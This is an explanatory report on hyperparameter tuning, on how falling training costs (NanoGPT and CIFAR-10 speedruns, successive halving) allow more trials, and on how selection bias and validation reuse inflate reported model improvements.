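# Faster training, more hyperparameter trials, and the reliability of reported model improvements

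## How is a model tuned, and how is an improvement shown?

Hyperparameter tuning means choosing the settings for training a model. A model such as an image classifier contains many weights, numerical values that a training program adjusts step by step until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Hyperparameters are values that researchers set before training begins, such as the size of each adjustment, the number of layers in the network, and the length of training. No formula gives their best values in advance, so researchers train the model several times with different settings and compare the results.

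This choice can matter as much as the choice of method. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues classified Amazon electronics reviews as positive or negative. The leading systems for this task were convolutional neural networks, which are far more elaborate than logistic regression, an old method that classifies a text by a weighted sum of its features. Yogatama and colleagues tuned seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, and it classified 91.56% of the reviews correctly, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional networks. The result of comparing two methods therefore also depends on how well each was tuned.

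### A small example

Suppose a researcher adds a new kind of layer to a standard image classifier and wants to know whether the altered network recognises images better. The standard network is the baseline, the existing method that the researcher compares with the new one. The researcher uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. The dataset is a common choice, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that more than 15,000 papers include CIFAR-10 scores.

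The collection comes with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The researcher splits the 50,000 again, here into a training set of 45,000 and a validation set of 5,000. The network learns its weights from the training set, and the researcher uses the validation set to compare differently trained networks and choose among them. The researcher uses the test set only after the choice is final, to estimate how well the chosen network does on new images.

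Three sets are necessary because a score is reliable only on data that played no part in producing the model. Training fits the weights to the training images, so a score on those images comes out too high. Using the validation images to choose the best model biases its validation score too, and Franceschi and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate needs a third set. Where data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They split the data into K parts, train K times with a different part held out each time, and average the K scores. The average is usually steadier than a single score, but it requires K rounds of training.

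The researcher tunes one hyperparameter, the learning rate, and keeps the others fixed. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. If it is too small, the network is still far from fully trained when training ends, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. A configuration is one complete choice of all the hyperparameters, so five learning rates make five configurations.

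Training also involves chance. The program draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the order of the images, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Training the same configuration with another seed produces a somewhat different network with a somewhat different score. The spread of such scores is the run-to-run noise. Here, a trial is one training run of one configuration with one seed, scored on the validation set. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, instead counts each configuration as a trial, which makes it harder to tell a new setting from a repeat of an old one.

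Suppose the researcher runs five trials, all with the same seed, and gets these accuracies (the share of images that the network classifies correctly):

| Learning rate | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | 91.8% |
| 0.01 | 93.4% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 93.9% |
| 0.3 | 88.7% |

The researcher keeps the network with learning rate 0.03 and scores it once on the test set, where it gets 94.0%. The baseline, trained with the learning rate its inventors published, gets 93.6% on the same test set. The researcher reports that the new layer improves accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or 40 images in 10,000.

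Apart from its treatment of the baseline, this is the procedure that Bergstra and Bengio (2012) call standard practice in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. They write λ for a configuration and Ψ(λ) for its average loss (a numerical measure of error) on the validation set. The search tries S configurations and returns the one with the lowest Ψ. The researcher wants the configuration with the lowest error on all possible images, but the procedure measures loss only on a finite validation set and compares only S of the possible configurations.

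The validation set is finite, so the best learning rate in the example is less certain than the table suggests. Bergstra and Bengio estimate the variance of an accuracy p measured on n images as p(1 − p)/(n − 1). With p = 0.94 and n = 5,000, the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, is about 0.34 percentage points. The winning learning rate leads the runner-up by 0.4 points, or 20 images, so 0.1 may well be as good as 0.03. When several trials are this close, Bergstra and Bengio average the test scores of all the trials, weighting each by the probability that its configuration is the best.

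### Ways of choosing the trials

Five values of one hyperparameter are easy to list by hand, but with six or ten hyperparameters a researcher needs a method for choosing which configurations to try. Many still rely on judgement. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024), a survey of one subfield, the use of deep learning to predict how fast software runs under different settings, found that 63 of 99 studies relied on manual tuning. A person who tunes by hand learns from each result, but other researchers can rarely retrace the steps. Franceschi and colleagues add that someone who keeps adjusting settings after looking at validation scores may end up exploiting chance features of the validation data.

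In grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and runs a trial for every combination. The number of trials is the product of the list lengths, so five values for each of six hyperparameters require 15,625 trials.

In random search, the researcher sets a range for each hyperparameter and draws every configuration at random from those ranges. Bergstra and Bengio showed that this usually beats a grid search because, on most data sets, only a few hyperparameters affect the score much. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, nine trials on a three-by-three grid test three values of it, while nine random trials test nine.

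Random search also makes it easy to calculate how much extra trials raise the chance of finding a good configuration. If a fraction p of the possible configurations is good, the chance that at least one of K random trials hits a good one is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Franceschi and colleagues give an example where one eighth of the search space is good, and 23 trials are enough for a 95% chance.

Bayesian search, or Bayesian optimization, uses the scores of past trials to pick the next one. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model predicts a score for every untried configuration, with a measure of uncertainty. The program uses these to calculate each configuration's expected improvement over the current best, runs the most promising one, adds the result to the model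 and repeats. Snoek and colleagues used this method to tune nine hyperparameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier on a validation set. The configuration they found had a test error of 14.98%, compared with 18% for settings that a human expert had carefully chosen. The search did not use the test images, so the lower error is good evidence that the tuning produced a real gain.

A newer option is to have an AI research agent do the tuning. This is a language-model program that edits training code, runs trials and decides what to try next. Two comparisons found no advantage in using language models only to choose hyperparameters. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), classical methods consistently won when all methods searched the same fixed set of hyperparameters. In *AgentHPOBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as random search. However, an agent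 allowed to rewrite the training code can search far more options than any list of hyperparameters contains.

All the trials in a grid or random search can be chosen before the first score comes in, but in manual tuning, Bayesian search and tuning by an agent, the choice of each new trial depends on earlier scores from the same validation set. This difference affects how reliable the result is.

### Why the reported gain may not be real

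The researcher in the example followed the usual steps but still has weak evidence for the 0.4-point improvement. Each learning rate and the baseline had only one seed, so luck alone could account for the difference. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one configuration of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 different seeds, and the accuracies ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested whether networks with lucky seeds also did better on other images. His configuration averaged 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. He split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and scored 60,000 fully trained networks on both. The network with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second.

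Selection bias is the amount by which a winner's score exceeds its true performance because it was picked for scoring highest. Picard and Jordan worked with small image classifiers, but the same noise also affects newer and larger models. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of language models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly between seeds, even when the seed changed only the initial weights and not the order of the training data. Most researchers who compare training methods at about this scale still do not repeat their runs with independent seeds, according to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which names two 2026 comparisons on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that ran each method only once.

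A gain can also come from using the same held-out data too often. The best-known case concerns ImageNet, a large image collection whose organizers scored contestants' systems on a test server and allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. According to the organizers, this let the team select the best of many nearly identical systems by test score and use the test data to decide what to develop next. The second advantage is a form of adaptive overfitting, in which each new trial is designed after seeing earlier scores on the same held-out data. The team apologised, and the organizers declared its results not directly comparable with those of others, but they did not calculate how many points the extra submissions had added.

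Tuning can overfit the validation set even when no one breaks a rule, because every tuning run reuses that set. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed the records of seven earlier tuning studies. In about 10% of cases, the search chose a configuration that had a better validation score than the default or the first one tried but was truly worse. In about 60%, they found no such harm.

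The example has another weakness that more images or seeds would not fix. The researcher ran five tuning trials for the new network and none for the baseline, which might also have reached 94.0% with a better learning rate. Something similar happened with optimizers, the rules a training program uses to adjust the weights in response to errors. AdamW has been the usual optimizer for language models, and the inventors of several rivals claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned only the learning rate of an AdamW recipe that a number of these inventors had used as their baseline. This made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the rivals. Some rivals were still faster when every optimizer was tuned with equal care, but by a smaller margin.

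### Cheap trials

For most of the field's history, searches were small because each trial took so long. Snoek and colleagues report that a grid search over 288 configurations of a program that sorts Wikipedia articles by topic took 60 to 120 days of processor time, at five to ten hours per trial. Picard's 10,000 runs took 30 seconds each, or about 83 hours in total, on a much smaller task and a much faster chip.

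Such a fall in the price of training raises two questions. The first is whether researchers and AI agents run more trials or spend the savings on larger models and longer runs. The second is what happens to the gains researchers report when the number of trials goes from five to five thousand, since each additional trial is another chance to find either a better configuration or a lucky score.

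## Does faster training lead researchers to run more trials?

The number of trials a researcher can run is N = B / c, where B is the total compute time available and c is the compute time per trial. If c falls to a tenth, the researcher can run ten times as many trials with the same B, but there is far less evidence about whether researchers do so than about how fast c has fallen.

### What 1,000 GPU-hours buy

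The NanoGPT speedrun is a well-documented case of falling training time. A speedrun is a public contest to train a fixed kind of model to a fixed score in the least time or the fewest steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a language model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, is 3.28 or lower (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). Every entrant uses eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs) and may change almost anything except the text.

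The contest started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. In May 2024 the program took 45 minutes to reach the target on eight GPUs, or 6 GPU-hours, so 1,000 GPU-hours was enough for about 167 runs. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, or 0.18 GPU-hours, and 1,000 GPU-hours was enough for about 5,500 runs.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record time to reach the target from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in October 2026. The machine's CPUs had been mostly idle during training, and Brunborg used them to build a lookup table of which words or word fragments follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This one change cut the time by 83%, slightly more than all the earlier records since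 January 2025 combined.

| Date of record | Time on 8 GPUs | GPU-hours per run | Runs for 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 6.0 | 167 |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | 0.67 | 1,500 |
| January 2025 | 2.93 min | 0.39 | 2,600 |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | 0.18 | 5,500 |
| October 2026 | 6.7 s | 0.015 | 67,000 |

The last column is an upper limit because the contest times don't include all of the work. Before training starts, a compiler translates the program into fast GPU code. In early 2025, this took around five minutes the first time a user ran the record program. The organizers banned a compiler setting that shortened the timed run by about 3 seconds but added about 25 minutes of untimed compilation.

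If every trial has a fixed overhead f in addition to its training time c, the budget B allows N = B / (c + f) trials, and f matters more as c shrinks. Five minutes of compilation before every run would lower the count from 167 to 150 for 45-minute runs, and from 67,000 to under 1,500 for 6.7-second runs. A search that varies only numbers such as the learning rate can usually compile once and reuse the result, but a search that keeps changing the network often has to recompile.

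The low price also applies only to this model, dataset and target loss. A researcher who needs a different dataset or a lower loss may have to pay more.

### What made the runs faster

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied what made training faster. One of its researchers, with help from the coding agent Claude Code, reviewed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. The researcher rated each record by how original its idea was and where the idea came from.

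Most of the speedup came from fairly ordinary changes. Records that METR rated shallow or moderate together made training roughly 21 times faster, compared with 31 times for all records combined. Since successive speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed a factor of only about 1.5. One shallow record, a 30% gain, came from adopting a newly released software library. Ideas that contributors imported from papers or libraries gave a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted gave 3.0, and ideas they invented during the contest gave 1.6.

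Hyperparameter tuning was one of the ordinary changes that shortened training. The first improvement on Karpathy's program, which cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes, used a better learning rate and a newer way of encoding each word's position in the text. In January 2025 a contributor lowered a limit on the size of the model's output scores from 30 to 15, which cut the record from 214 to 204 seconds. These shorter runs reduced the computing time needed for the next round of tuning.

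A second analysis, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, compared the time of each record with an estimate of the arithmetic operations it needed. Nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the hardware and other software improvements added a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. Jordan's figures for early 2025 fit this. The record program then processed 0.73 billion tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's, and this 14-fold saving in text is close to the 15-fold saving in time. A method that needs fewer operations should also speed up trials on most other hardware, while code written for one kind of chip may not.

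Both analyses rely on a language model's judgement, METR's for labels and the other for labels and operation counts. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* also assigned each record to a single category, even when the record combined several changes. The post acknowledges that its labels are subjective, but the record times come from logs.

### Other tasks with very short runs

The image dataset CIFAR-10 has an older speed contest. Its usual target is 94% accuracy, which the Stanford competition DAWNBench set for its 2017–2020 rounds. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, converted the earlier records to seconds on one A100, an Nvidia GPU from the generation before the H100:

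| Training program | A100-seconds to 94% |
|---|---|
| Final DAWNBench winner, 2019 | about 32 |
| Page, 2019 | about 10.4 |
| tysam-code, 2023 | 6.3 |
| Jordan, 2024 | 3.29 |

An ordinary training run of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, takes about five minutes. At that speed, 1,000 GPU-hours is enough for 12,000 runs. At 3.29 seconds per run, it is enough for more than a million. Higher accuracy targets take longer, with 10.4 seconds for 95% and 46.3 seconds for 96%.

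Jordan's baseline took 18.3 seconds to train, even with a well-chosen learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The largest single reduction, to 8.0 seconds, came from fixing the first layer of the network in advance so that it removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. Several smaller changes brought the time to 3.83 seconds. Compiling the program saved another 0.54 seconds per run, but compilation can take several minutes, and a three-minute compilation saves time overall only after about 330 runs. Jordan therefore published both versions and recommends the compiled one for experiments that train many networks at once.

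Jordan and his collaborators settled many details of Muon, an optimizer now in wide use, through quick CIFAR-10 runs while they were trying to set speed records. Muon was then used to set a NanoGPT record in October 2024, and METR notes that the developers of two much larger language models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. The number of trials that went into Muon is not public.

Contests of this kind have spread to other models. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* introduced a single-GPU contest for training a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. The record training time has fallen from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. A thousand GPU-hours was once enough for about 800 runs and is now enough for about 65,000.

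Reinforcement learning became faster in a different way. A program learns by acting in a simulated world, such as a game, and running the simulator often takes most of the time. Chris Lu's library PureJaxRL moves the simulator onto the same GPU as the training, so one chip can run thousands of copies side by side. Lu trained 2,048 agents to balance a pole on a cart in about half the time a standard program needed to train one. If each agent has its own learning rate or seed, this amounts to 2,048 trials in one run. The method works only for simulators rewritten for the GPU, and balancing a pole is among the easiest tasks in the field.

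### Stopping bad trials early

Researchers can also use less compute per trial without making training faster. Most configurations in a search are poor, and many of them look poor after a few minutes. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) look back on successive halving, an algorithm that exploits this. It trains many configurations for a short time, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one or two remain.

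Their example has a budget of four full-length training runs. A conventional search would train four configurations to the end. Successive halving uses the same budget for 16:

| Round | Configurations still running | Extra training for each, as a share of a full run | Total cost, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2/16 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/16 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 8/16 | 1 |

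Every round uses the same amount of compute, because the number of configurations halves while the training for each one doubles. The last two configurations have completed 15/16 of a full run. In the example, the best of the 16 reaches 93% accuracy, compared with 89% for the best of the four.

Jamieson and Talwalkar also proved how large a budget is enough to find the best configuration. Suppose a search has n configurations, and let ν_i be the loss that configuration i would reach after very long training, with ν_1 the lowest. Let γ_i(t) be a bound on how far its loss after t epochs (passes over the training data) can be from ν_i. Configuration i is distinguishable from the best one once this bound shrinks to half the gap between their eventual losses, which takes γ_i⁻¹((ν_i − ν_1)/2) epochs. The sum of these epoch counts over all configurations except the best is H, a measure of the search's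 difficulty. Successive halving finds the best configuration if the budget is at least about log₂(n) × H epochs, while training all configurations equally needs n times the largest term in the sum.

For example, if 14 of 16 configurations are clearly bad after 2 epochs and one close rival needs 64 epochs to be told apart from the best, then H is 14 × 2 + 64 = 92. Successive halving needs about 4 × 92 = 368 epochs, compared with 16 × 64 = 1,024 for equal training. The saving is large here because most configurations are easy to reject, and it shrinks as more of them come close to the best.

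The proof assumes that each configuration's loss curve is deterministic, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a good configuration from one that did well because of a lucky seed.

The difficult choice is when to make the first cut. If it comes too early, a configuration that learns slowly at first but ends up best may be among the ones dropped, and if it comes too late, the search has already spent most of its budget on bad configurations. Hyperband, which Jamieson, Talwalkar and three colleagues published in 2017, avoids choosing by running several versions of successive halving in parallel, each with a different first cut. With a budget of 12 full runs, for example, it might do the following:

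- start 16 configurations and make the first cut after 1/16 of a run, as in the table;
- start 8 others, cut to 4 after a quarter of a run and to 2 after half, and train those two to the end;
- train 4 more to the end without any cuts.

Each of these uses as much training as four full runs. The search tries 28 configurations, whereas a conventional one would try 12. It includes the four uncut runs in case early scores are misleading.

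Before Hyperband, Jamieson and Talwalkar compared random search with two Bayesian methods on 117 tuning problems. The Bayesian methods beat random search but lost to random search run at twice the speed. For those problems, doubling the number of trials helped more than choosing them cleverly. This is the clearest evidence in their talk that the number of trials matters. It gives researchers a reason to use faster training to run more trials, but it isn't evidence of how often they do.

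### Other uses for the time saved

Researchers can use faster training to run more seeds instead of more configurations. With 1,000 GPU-hours at 81.2 seconds per run, a researcher can try about 5,500 configurations once each, or train the 167 configurations that the same compute allowed in 2024 with 33 seeds each. The second option measures each configuration much more precisely.

Jordan's CIFAR-10 work shows this use clearly. He compared a new rule for when to mirror training images with the old one in 12 training set-ups. For precision, he averaged 400 runs for every result, which required at least 9,600 trained networks. He also calculates how many runs are needed to detect a very small gain. If a setting raises average accuracy by 0.02 percentage points and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.14, it takes (1.645 × 0.14 / 0.02)² ≈ 133 runs on average to reach the usual 5% significance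 level. These runs take 11.1 GPU-hours at five minutes each, or 7.3 minutes at 3.29 seconds each. The calculation assumes that the baseline's average is already known. If the researcher has to measure that as well, the baseline and the new setting each need about 265 runs.

Some very large run counts come from studies that did no tuning. Jordan cites a 2022 study by Ilyas and colleagues that trained 3 million CIFAR-10 networks on different subsets of the training images to learn how each image affects the model's answers. At 34 seconds per network, that is about 28,000 GPU-hours. Jordan's own study of run-to-run noise used 180,000 training runs. Fast training made both studies possible, but neither involved a search for a better configuration, so a count of training runs can greatly overstate the number of configurations that researchers compare.

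Researchers can also spend the savings on larger models. Jordan scaled the speedrun recipe of October 2024 up to 1.5 billion weights, about 12 times as many as the contest model. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. At the 2024 price of about $3.44 per GPU-hour given in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, 1,000 GPU-hours cost about $3,440, enough for about 15 such runs. A researcher who uses the faster recipe to train the larger model can therefore afford fewer trials than the 167 that the slow recipe allowed on the small one. According to the same post, much of the software work on training, such as faster attention code and better ways of splitting a model over many chips, mainly makes larger models possible.

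The researcher's own time also limits the number of trials. One machine with eight GPUs takes 125 hours, just over five days, to use 1,000 GPU-hours. Keeping it busy takes 32 new configurations a day at 45 minutes per run, and about 1,060 a day at 81 seconds per run. A program can easily draw that many for a random search over learning rates, but a person who wants to think about each result before planning the next trial can't keep up.

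According to METR's analysis, Station, an AI system from the company Dualverse AI, found that the compiled speedrun program had been ignoring its window size setting for months. Anyone who varied that setting during those months would have been comparing identical programs, so any difference in scores would have been noise, no matter how many trials they ran.

### Evidence on how many trials people run

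The direct evidence that faster training leads to more trials consists mostly of individual accounts. One is *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by a record holder who came up with most of the improvements that lowered the record to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The writer was a hobbyist who had worked on language models for about six months. At first the writer tried hard to predict whether an idea would work, but later tested any plausible idea immediately. The post recommends having many ideas over having good ones, and estimates that it takes about 20 bad ideas to get a good one.

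This is what one would expect if researchers run cheap trials instead of thinking carefully before each one. Some of the findings would have been hard to reach by reasoning alone. The program used 64 adjustable numbers to weight its internal connections, and the writer noticed that it ran faster with 56 or 72, for reasons that are still not fully clear. Each run had become cheap, but the writer says the project still used up a noticeable amount of personal savings. The post doesn't say how many trials were run, and its writer chose to enter a speed contest, which is not typical of researchers in general.

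AI research agents are the clearest example of running many trials. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that did about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. Agents don't get tired of reading results, so human attention mostly stops limiting the number of trials.

Brunborg's list of speedrun records contains 76 improvements since January 2025, and 31 of them cut the record by less than 1%. Contributors probably ran many trials to find so many small gains, but the list doesn't show how many because it includes only the ideas that worked. METR makes the same point about the four records that credit an AI agent, for which neither the number of failed attempts nor the computing power used is known.

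The timing of the records is also hard to reconcile with a simple link between speed and activity. From early 2025 to July 2025 the record stayed near 3 minutes, and almost no one improved on it, even though runs were 15 times as fast as at the start of the contest. After July new records came quickly again, although runs were hardly any faster. Interest in the contest, new contributors and new ideas must have mattered too. But records are only a rough stand-in for trials, and many people may have been trying and failing in those months.

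Repeated surveys could show whether researchers run more trials as training gets faster. In 2020 Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux asked researchers with papers at two leading conferences how they had set their hyperparameters and how many trials they had run, but their survey covered only one period. A good test would follow the same kinds of projects over several years and record the number of configurations and seeds and the total computing power for each.

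### Where large searches remain too expensive

A search of thousands of full-length trials is still too expensive for the largest models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At this scale, 167 full runs, the number that fit into 1,000 GPU-hours in the first speedrun, would cost about $930 million. Stopping bad runs early helps, but trying 16 configurations with the compute of four full runs, as in the example above, would still cost about $22 million.

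DeepSeek's figure leaves out the earlier research and the experiments on the model's design and data. Published costs often omit these, so the price of a final run is a poor guide to how much searching came before it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training runs of models it released.

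Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's development budget in one year went to experiments, basic research and unreleased models, rather than to training the models it released. The estimate did not count trials, and the same billions could pay for a few very large experiments or many small ones. A single year's estimate also cannot show whether cheaper training has changed the mix. Developers at this scale have a strong reason to do most of their tuning on small models, where trials are cheap, and use the best settings on the large one.

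## How much of the best score among many trials is luck?

How much of the best score is luck depends mainly on how noisy each score is and how much the configurations truly differ. The number of trials also matters, but less.

### The size of selection bias

Suppose a researcher runs k trials, each with a different configuration. Every configuration has a true quality, meaning the accuracy it would reach on average over all seeds and an unlimited supply of new images. The researcher sees only a score, which is the true quality plus noise. Assume that true quality is normally distributed across configurations with standard deviation t, and that the noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, and independent from trial to trial. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²).

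Let m(k) be the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. The best of k scores therefore exceeds the mean score by m(k)·√(t² + s²) on average.

Only part of this lead is real. When quality and noise are both normal, the best estimate of a configuration's true lead over the average is its lead in score multiplied by t²/(t² + s²). This fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences, and it applies to the winner as well. The winner's lead therefore consists of:

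- a real part, m(k)·t²/√(t² + s²);
- a lucky part, m(k)·s²/√(t² + s²), which is the selection bias.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the same bias and calls the fraction the reliability of a score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) also derives the bias, and notes that the part that isn't luck matches an equation from animal breeding, where offspring inherit only a share of their parents' lead over the herd. Decision theorists call this bias the optimizer's curse.

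For example, let true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points and the noise one of 0.3. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 64% of the winner's lead is real. In percentage points, rounded:

| Trials | Winner's lead over the average score | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
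| 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.23 | 0.69 |

Running more trials usually finds a truly better configuration, but it also inflates that configuration's score more. Both effects grow slowly. Running a thousand times as many trials multiplies each by only 2.5. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the number of runs that fit into 1,000 GPU-hours rose 400-fold, from 167 to 67,000, but m(k) rose only from about 2.7 to 4.3.

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that, for a given level of noise, the bias is largest when all the configurations are equally good. In that case (t = 0), the whole lead is due to luck, and the bias is m(k)·s.

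If every model in a set has a true accuracy of 94% and is scored on 10,000 examples, the standard error of each score is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000), or 0.24 percentage points. If the noise is independent, the best score among 10 such models is 0.37 points too high on average, the best among 100 is 0.60 points too high, and the best among 1,000 is 0.77 points too high. With only 1,000 examples, the best score among 1,000 models would be 2.4 points too high on average.

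The size of the validation set therefore matters more than the number of trials. Using four times as many validation examples halves the standard error and so halves the bias. Halving the bias by running fewer trials would mean cutting the search from 1,000 trials to 12, which would remove most of the chance of finding a better configuration.

Selection bias can arise even with a single trial if the researcher keeps a change only when it beats the current best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a change that lowers the true score by e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. The change looks like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, its measured effect is on average 1.53e too high, so the change appears to raise the score by about 0.5e.

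### When quality does not follow a bell curve

The formula assumes that true quality is normally distributed, but in real searches it often isn't. In the example with five learning rates, the accuracies ran from 88.7% to 94.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Most of that spread came from one learning rate that was far too high. With noise of 0.34 points, the formula gives a selection bias of only 0.06 points. But only the learning rates 0.03 and 0.1, which scored 94.3% and 93.9%, were really competing for the best score. If these two were equally good and their noise independent, the higher score would be 0.56 × 0.34 = 0.19 points too high on average.

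So the spread that matters is among configurations close to the top, where it is usually small. Quality also has a ceiling, because no learning rate makes a given network arbitrarily good. Once a search has found several configurations near that ceiling, further trials add little real improvement but still add chances of a lucky score, so luck accounts for more of the winner's lead. The table above therefore probably understates the share of luck in very long searches.

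### Why a shared validation set reduces the bias

The calculation for 94% accuracy assumed independent noise, but researchers normally score every trial on the same validation images. If the set happens to contain many blurred images, all the networks score lower. This shared error shifts every score by the same amount, so only the noise that differs between trials can affect which one scores best.

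Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in any two trials. For equally good models, this correlation reduces the bias from m(k)·s to m(k)·s·√(1 − ρ). A researcher can estimate ρ for two classifiers with the same accuracy p from d, the share of images that exactly one of them classifies correctly, using 1 − ρ = d / (2p(1 − p)). For two independent models with 94% accuracy, d would be 11.3%. If d is only 3%, then 1 − ρ is 0.27, and the best of 1,000 models looks 0.40 points too good instead of 0.77.

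Jordan's fast CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points between seeds at about 94% accuracy, well below the 0.24 points expected if errors on different test images were independent. With a standard deviation of 0.14 points, the best of 1,000 seeds would overstate accuracy by about 0.45 points.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the effect directly for AutoML programs, which choose and tune a model automatically. For 58 classification data sets, it compared the best test score among the first candidates of a search with the test score of the candidate that the validation data would have picked. The best test score was higher by an average of 0.11 accuracy points with 2 candidates, 0.13 with 10 and 0.27 with 80. These figures are not directly comparable with the formula, which measures the winner's lead over the average candidate rather than over one picked using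 validation data. They still support the main point that the standard error of one model's accuracy is the wrong scale for this kind of luck.

The winning score still includes the shared error. If the validation images are easier than usual, every trial scores too high, including the winner. The comparison between trials is therefore more reliable than the accuracy itself.

### Where the noise comes from

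The limited number of validation examples, the seed, and the particular split of the data into training and validation sets all add noise to the score. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared these sources of noise on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and two language-understanding tests. For each source, they trained 200 times with new random choices, holding everything else fixed.

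Resampling the data caused the most variation, and the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) predicted this variation well for the classification tasks. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training data. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated entire tuning searches 20 times, with up to 200 trials in each, and the results varied about as much as they did with new initial weights. Two researchers who tune the same method with the same budget can therefore end up with different settings and different scores.

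Published gains at the time were not much larger than this noise. Among the results that Bouthillier and colleagues collected, the average improvement over the previous best was about two standard deviations of a single benchmark score. The chance difference between two such scores has a standard deviation 1.4 times as large, so the average improvement was only about 1.4 standard deviations of that difference.

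The 10,000 seeds that Picard tried on CIFAR-10 allow a direct check of m(k), because every run used the same configuration and the whole lead of the best run came from its seed:

| Runs of one configuration | Average | Standard deviation | Predicted best | Actual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 short runs, CIFAR-10 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 90.91% | 90.83% |
| 500 longer runs, CIFAR-10 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 91.31% | 91.41% |
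| 50 runs, ImageNet | 75.48% | 0.10 | 75.70% | 75.69% |

The predictions are within 0.1 points each time. Longer training barely reduced the noise. The ImageNet runs all started from the same pretrained network, so their seeds changed only the last layer and the order of the images, and Picard expects that training from scratch would vary more. He also points out that a researcher who keeps tweaking a model is unintentionally searching through seeds. Each tweak produces a new random outcome even if it does nothing useful, and the researcher keeps the tweaks that happened to score well.

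#### Noise in language models

Developers of language models usually have plenty of validation text, so most of the noise in their scores comes from the seed. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a model with 50 million parameters five times, changing only the seed. The validation loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027. The finite validation set, about 800 million tokens, contributed a standard deviation of only 0.0006, or about 5% of the total variance, so a larger validation set would hardly help.

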